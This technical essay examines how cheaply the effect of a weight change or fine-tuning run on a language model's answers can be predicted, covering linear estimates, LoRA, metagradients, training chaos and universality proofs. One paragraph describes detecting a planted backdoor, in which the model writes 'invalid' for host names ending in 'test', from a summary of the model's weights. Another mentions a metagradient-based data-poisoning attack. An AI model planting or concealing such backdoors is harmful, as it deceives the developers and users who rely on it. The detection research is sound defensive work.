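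Forward-mode differentiation gives the same estimate without a backward pass. Each layer passes on its usual vector x along with x′, the amount by which the weight change has shifted x. After multiplication by a matrix W that changes by ΔW, the new shift is Wx′ + ΔWx. This takes about three times the arithmetic of an ordinary pass, so running the changed network once always takes less. But in a network of L layers, forward mode needs only L sequential layer computations, while a forward and a backward pass together need 2L.

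### Changes to the last layer and low-rank changes

If only the output layer changes, computing the exact effect takes very little extra computation. This layer multiplies the final vector h by a matrix W to get a score for each token. After the change, the scores are (W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh, and the original network has already computed h and Wh. If h has 8,192 numbers, finding the new scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney" requires only two rows of ΔW and takes about 33,000 operations. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses this case as a simplified model of fine-tuning, in which an exact formula gives the change in every score after a training step.

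*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) applies a similar shortcut to a real review task. A script condenses a weight change into a one-page summary for a language model to read. For part of the summary, it feeds the vector for the token "test" into the last feed-forward step of the original and the changed network, then lists the five tokens whose scores rise most. One list included "invalid". A reader who knew that the host names in the example tasks ended in "test" could infer that the changed model would write "invalid" there instead. The script does not run the model on a prompt, so its scores are not probabilities of what the model will write.

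Low-rank changes also take little work to handle. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, restricts the change in each matrix to the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67,108,864 entries. A rank-8 change to it has 131,072 numbers (8,192 × 8 in B and 8 × 8,192 in A), or 512 times fewer.

The number of operations needed for the dot product shrinks by the same factor, because for one token the gradient of a matrix is also a product of two vectors, the matrix's input x and a vector s of the slopes of f with respect to the matrix's outputs. The effect of the change is then the dot product of two eight-number vectors, sB and Ax. Computing both vectors and their dot product takes about 262,000 operations, compared with 134 million for a change without this structure.

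The table compares the methods for a network with 100 billion weights and a question of 20 tokens.

| Method | Operations once per question | Operations for each weight change |
|---|---|---|
| Running the changed network | None | 4 trillion |
| Linear estimate, all weights changed | 12 trillion | 200 billion |
| Linear estimate, rank-8 change to one matrix | 8 trillion | 5.2 million |
| Exact scores of two tokens, output layer changed | 4 trillion | 33,000 |

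### Why a change in an early layer spreads

Calculating the exact effect of even a small change in an early layer requires rerunning most of the network. If a developer changes one matrix in layer 3 of a 100-layer network, the results of layers 1 and 2 stay valid, but the other 98 layers have to run again, because layer 3 has new weights and the layers after it receive different vectors. If the change is in layer 90, only 11 layers have to run again.

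Low rank makes the effect of a weight change easier to estimate, but only for the first few layers. Right after a rank-8 change, eight numbers per token describe the whole difference between the old and new vectors. They stop being enough because later steps alter the difference in ways that depend on the vectors themselves. The feed-forward step, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. It passes on the full 0.3 when an entry rises from 1 to 1.3, but only 0.2 when an entry rises from −0.1 to 0.2, because the old value becomes zero. The effect of softmax in the attention layers also depends on the vectors.

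The linear estimate avoids this work by assuming that every later layer responds to the shift as it would to a tiny one. For the entry at −0.1, a tiny shift has no effect, so the estimate misses the 0.2. A large network has many such entries, and their errors may partly cancel, so the estimate's accuracy has to be measured.

### Estimating a training run that nobody has carried out

For target 4, the weight change is unknown, but the linear method can still give an estimate if we assume that the gradients stay the same throughout training. A training step on one email moves the weights against the gradient of the error on that email, so its effect on f is minus the step size times the dot product of that gradient with the gradient of f. Adding up these effects for all 500 customer-service emails gives an estimate for the whole run, which treats its 63 steps as one large step.

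All the gradients come from the starting weights, so a computer can work them out in parallel. For a 100-layer network, this takes 200 successive layers of computation instead of 12,600, but it still takes as much arithmetic as training on the emails once.

A more careful version accounts for an example having less effect once the network fits it. It uses the dot products between the gradients of all pairs of examples, which form a table called the neural tangent kernel. If the kernel stays constant during training, solving a set of linear equations gives the final network's outputs. For simplified training, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that the gap between the real and the linearized network grows at most in proportion to training time. The bound is smaller when the gradient changes slowly as the weights move.

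A small sample of the kernel can be enough for a rough forecast of which tasks a model will learn well. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the kernel for 32 examples from each task. This took 33 seconds for the grammar task, compared with 187 seconds for fine-tuning, and 245 seconds for a large set of Yelp reviews, compared with nearly 13 hours. A single number from the kernel gave the forecast, provided that the same layers were trained in each case. That number could not be used to predict how the model would answer a particular question.

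*In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports another coarse forecast. The researchers trained a model on eight Python libraries, one at a time. It gained 10.7 percentage points on libraries where its accuracy had been below 28 percent, but only 2.7 on one where it had scored 31.1 percent. Testing the model on a few hundred questions before training therefore gave a useful warning that the gain might be small. Two of the four predictors that the researchers tried failed, and nothing they measured from the model file alone predicted the gain.

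### Metagradients

The gradients can also account for the whole training run. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute a metagradient, the slope of a trained model's behavior with respect to some part of its training setup, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, or the importance of each training example.

Computing a metagradient requires working backward through the training run, from the last step to the first. Storing every intermediate result would take terabytes even for a toy task like recognizing handwritten digits. The REPLAY algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues saves the network's state at some steps and recomputes the others as needed. For T training steps and a chosen k, it runs through training 1 + log_k T times and stores on the order of k log_k T states. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, that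 means four runs through training and about 30 stored states instead of 1,000.

They used metagradients to improve training setups step by step:

- **Choosing image data.** On a competition to pick training data for a model that links images and text, their selection scored 0.22. The previous best was 0.18, and using all the data scored 0.13.
- **Choosing instruction data.** Their selection raised the accuracy of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, by 1.5 and 1.3 percentage points on two tests, compared with training on everything.
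- **Damaging a model.** By altering a small fraction of the training images, they cut an image classifier's accuracy from 92 to 78 percent. The best earlier attack cut it to 91.

Metagradients of standard training runs were often infinite or useless, because the result changed erratically with the setup. Engstrom and colleagues got usable ones by making the network wider, moving a normalization step and scaling down the final outputs. These changes slightly reduced accuracy.

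*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used metagradients to predict how a model would have behaved without some of its training data. The method gives each training example a weight of 1 and computes how the model's error on a test question would change with that weight. To estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, it sets their weights to 0 and adds up the estimated effects of the individual changes. For one test question and 500 training emails, the metagradient is a list of 500 numbers, one per email. Adding five numbers from the list gives an estimate for any of the about 255 billion ways to remove five emails.

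For models retrained without a random 1 percent of the data, the estimates and the actual results had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. The estimates got worse as more data was removed, as the linear estimate does for larger changes. Each question took three to five times as much computation as training the model.

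*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy falls as the computing budget shrinks. One backward replay of training can give the metagradient of any weighted combination of questions, so replays for a few well-chosen combinations can replace separate replays for many questions. The table shows the rank correlation for 500 questions after 1 percent of the data is removed.

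| Replays for 500 questions | Image classifier | Fine-tuned language model, 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using only a tenth of the replays lost most of the accuracy. With all the replays, the linear estimate was nearly perfect for the fine-tuned language model, even when 5 percent of the data was missing. For the image classifier, the estimate's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.78. The two models differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but the result suggests that fine-tuning an already trained model can be very regular.

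These methods estimate small departures from a completed run, but Target 4 concerns a run that hasn't happened. Estimating that run from "no training" means raising every example's weight from 0 to 1, which is a far larger change than removing one example in a hundred.

A linear estimate leaves out curvature, so more computation can't remove its error. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) includes curvature and higher-order effects, and proves that predictions can then be as accurate as desired. Predicting to within ε what the model would output if it had been trained without a few of its examples takes about 1/ε² times as much computation as running the trained model once, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about 100 times as much for an error of 0.1, and 10,000 times for 0.01. Preparing for these predictions beforehand takes the same multiple of the computation used in the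 original training, and the stored data takes up as much space as that many models.

The proof assumes that the higher-order effects shrink quickly. Gunn calls this property stability and checked it only in a few experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model. If large models are stable too, developers could predict the effect of dropping some training data with much less compute than retraining. The prediction would still take more compute than running the retrained model once, if they already had it.

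### Chaos in long training runs

A linear estimate also fails if training magnifies small differences. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain how this happens in *Gradients are Not All You Need*. For each training step, a matrix describes how a small difference in the weights before the step changes by the end of it. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over the whole run, so a difference that grows by 1 percent at each step is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

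The Lyapunov exponent, Λ, is the average logarithmic rate at which differences grow per step. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the rule that a difference of size δ reaches size 1 after about log(1/δ)/Λ steps. If differences grow by 1 percent per step, a difference of one millionth takes about 1,390 steps to reach size 1, and a difference of one billionth takes about 2,080. An estimate that is initially a thousand times more precise therefore stays useful for only about 700 more steps. An exact simulation doesn't have this problem, since it makes no errors for training to magnify.

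Metz and colleagues found such growth when they differentiated through training runs in which small networks were updated by a learned optimizer, a network that decides how to update another network. They chose this example to show the instability, which did not appear in many other directions they tried. When they averaged over slightly different versions of the optimizer, the results varied smoothly. So the average outcome of many runs may be predictable even if the outcome of a single run is not.

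In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), the distance between small networks that started out nearly identical grew exponentially for about 30 passes through the data. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that nearly all starting points showed this sensitivity at the learning rate where training was fastest. If larger networks behave the same way, training may be hardest to predict at the settings developers prefer.

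The evidence from larger networks is more mixed. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, after slightly changing the weights of one copy. Changing one weight at the very start of training was enough to make the copies end up as different networks. The same change had much less effect when made 0.5 percent of the way through training. The distance between the copies grew over time, but not exponentially.

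Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights. However, this depended on the task, and for some language models more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a chaotic early phase of training, followed by a calmer one in which the neural tangent kernel stabilizes. The linear estimate requires a stable kernel, so it should work better late in training than early.

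Differences can also grow over a long answer, because once a modified copy writes one token that the original would not have written, all its later text builds on that token. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of this process.

### Gradient descent as a general computer

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. Researchers have designed networks for which this procedure carries out an arbitrary program. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), the construction has two main parts:

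1. **Memory.** Each bit of the program's memory is the sign of a weight. A control unit can block the path from that weight to the output, in which case a training step leaves the weight alone. If the path is open and the network gives a wrong answer, the training step multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the bit.
2. **Computation.** A fixed group of units reads the current example and the memory, works out what the memory should contain next, and sets the control units. These units always operate where their output is flat, so their slopes are zero and training never changes them.

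Each training step therefore carries out one step of the program, and the final weights contain the result. With suitable starting weights, a network of polynomial size can imitate any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The construction still works with a limited amount of noise in the gradients.

*Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training* (2020) takes a more geometric approach, giving each possible state of a Turing machine its own corner in a very high-dimensional space and shaping the error so that the steepest way down from each corner leads to the corner for the next state. Other simple procedures can be just as hard to predict. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (2018) lists earlier proofs that finding the final result of local search, or of a common method for grouping data, is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount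 of memory.

If a method could predict the result of any training run in a fixed number of layers, it could also compute the result of any polynomial-time program at fixed depth, because the program could be written as a training run. As with the circuit value problem, this is probably impossible, provided that setting up the run takes little computation. A general shortcut for predicting training is therefore unlikely. The argument doesn't rule out moderate savings in arithmetic, because running a program by training adds overhead.

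This worst case involves starting weights that encode a computer. Nobody fine-tunes a chatbot from such weights, and a method that fails on them can still work well on ordinary networks. The near-perfect estimates by Chen and colleagues show that some fine-tuning runs are highly predictable.

### A developer and a network in one pass

A developer with plenty of computing power can use these estimates to save money. The developer has the weights, can store gradients and reuse them for thousands of changes, and can use several training runs' worth of computation to calculate a metagradient. If an estimate looks doubtful, the developer can run the changed network.

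A network can't use any of these methods in the middle of a forward pass. It can't read its weights, and a gradient calculation would need twice as many successive layers as the network has. Forward-mode differentiation would fit in L layers, but only if someone built the network to carry the shifts along with its usual vectors. Even the effect of a change to the output layer is hard to estimate, because the final vector h appears only at the end of the pass, when no layers remain to multiply it by ΔW.

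The developer could compute a metagradient of 500 numbers in advance and fit it in the prompt, so that the network only had to add up a few of them. But then the developer has made the prediction, and any other network that can add could get the same answer. The developer could also fine-tune the network on many examples of weight changes and the answers they led to. The network might then learn its own shortcut for changes of that kind. The simulator by Panigrahi and colleagues carries out the training steps instead of using a shortcut, and so far it has done three.

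### Measuring accuracy against computing cost

A graph of each estimate's accuracy against the compute it used would show whether shortcuts exist for realistic changes. Researchers could take one language model and prepare modified copies: one rounded to four bits, several with rank-8 changes in early, middle and late layers, and several fine-tuned for 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. They would run every copy on the same questions and record its actual answers. They would then test how well each estimation method predicts those answers, using from a thousandth to ten times the compute needed to run the copy.

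The score should cover equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so that a method can't succeed by always making the same prediction. The researchers would also have to report the computation used for preparation separately from the computation used for each estimate, because a gradient that takes 12 trillion operations is worth computing for a thousand changes but not for one.

If some method predicted most of the changed answers with a hundredth of the compute of a full run, the premise that no shortcut exists would be false for those changes. If accuracy stayed low until the method used nearly as much compute as a full run, the premise would hold in practice, even without a proof. The graph by Chen and colleagues makes this kind of comparison, but only for the removal of training data, and it shows errors rather than answers.

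A second graph should show accuracy against the number of successive layers, because a method could save a great deal of arithmetic and still need a backward pass. That would suit a developer but not a network that has to answer in one pass. Researchers could also ask the original network the same questions, giving it a description of each change and allowing no written reasoning. Its score would measure how much of any available shortcut it had learned.
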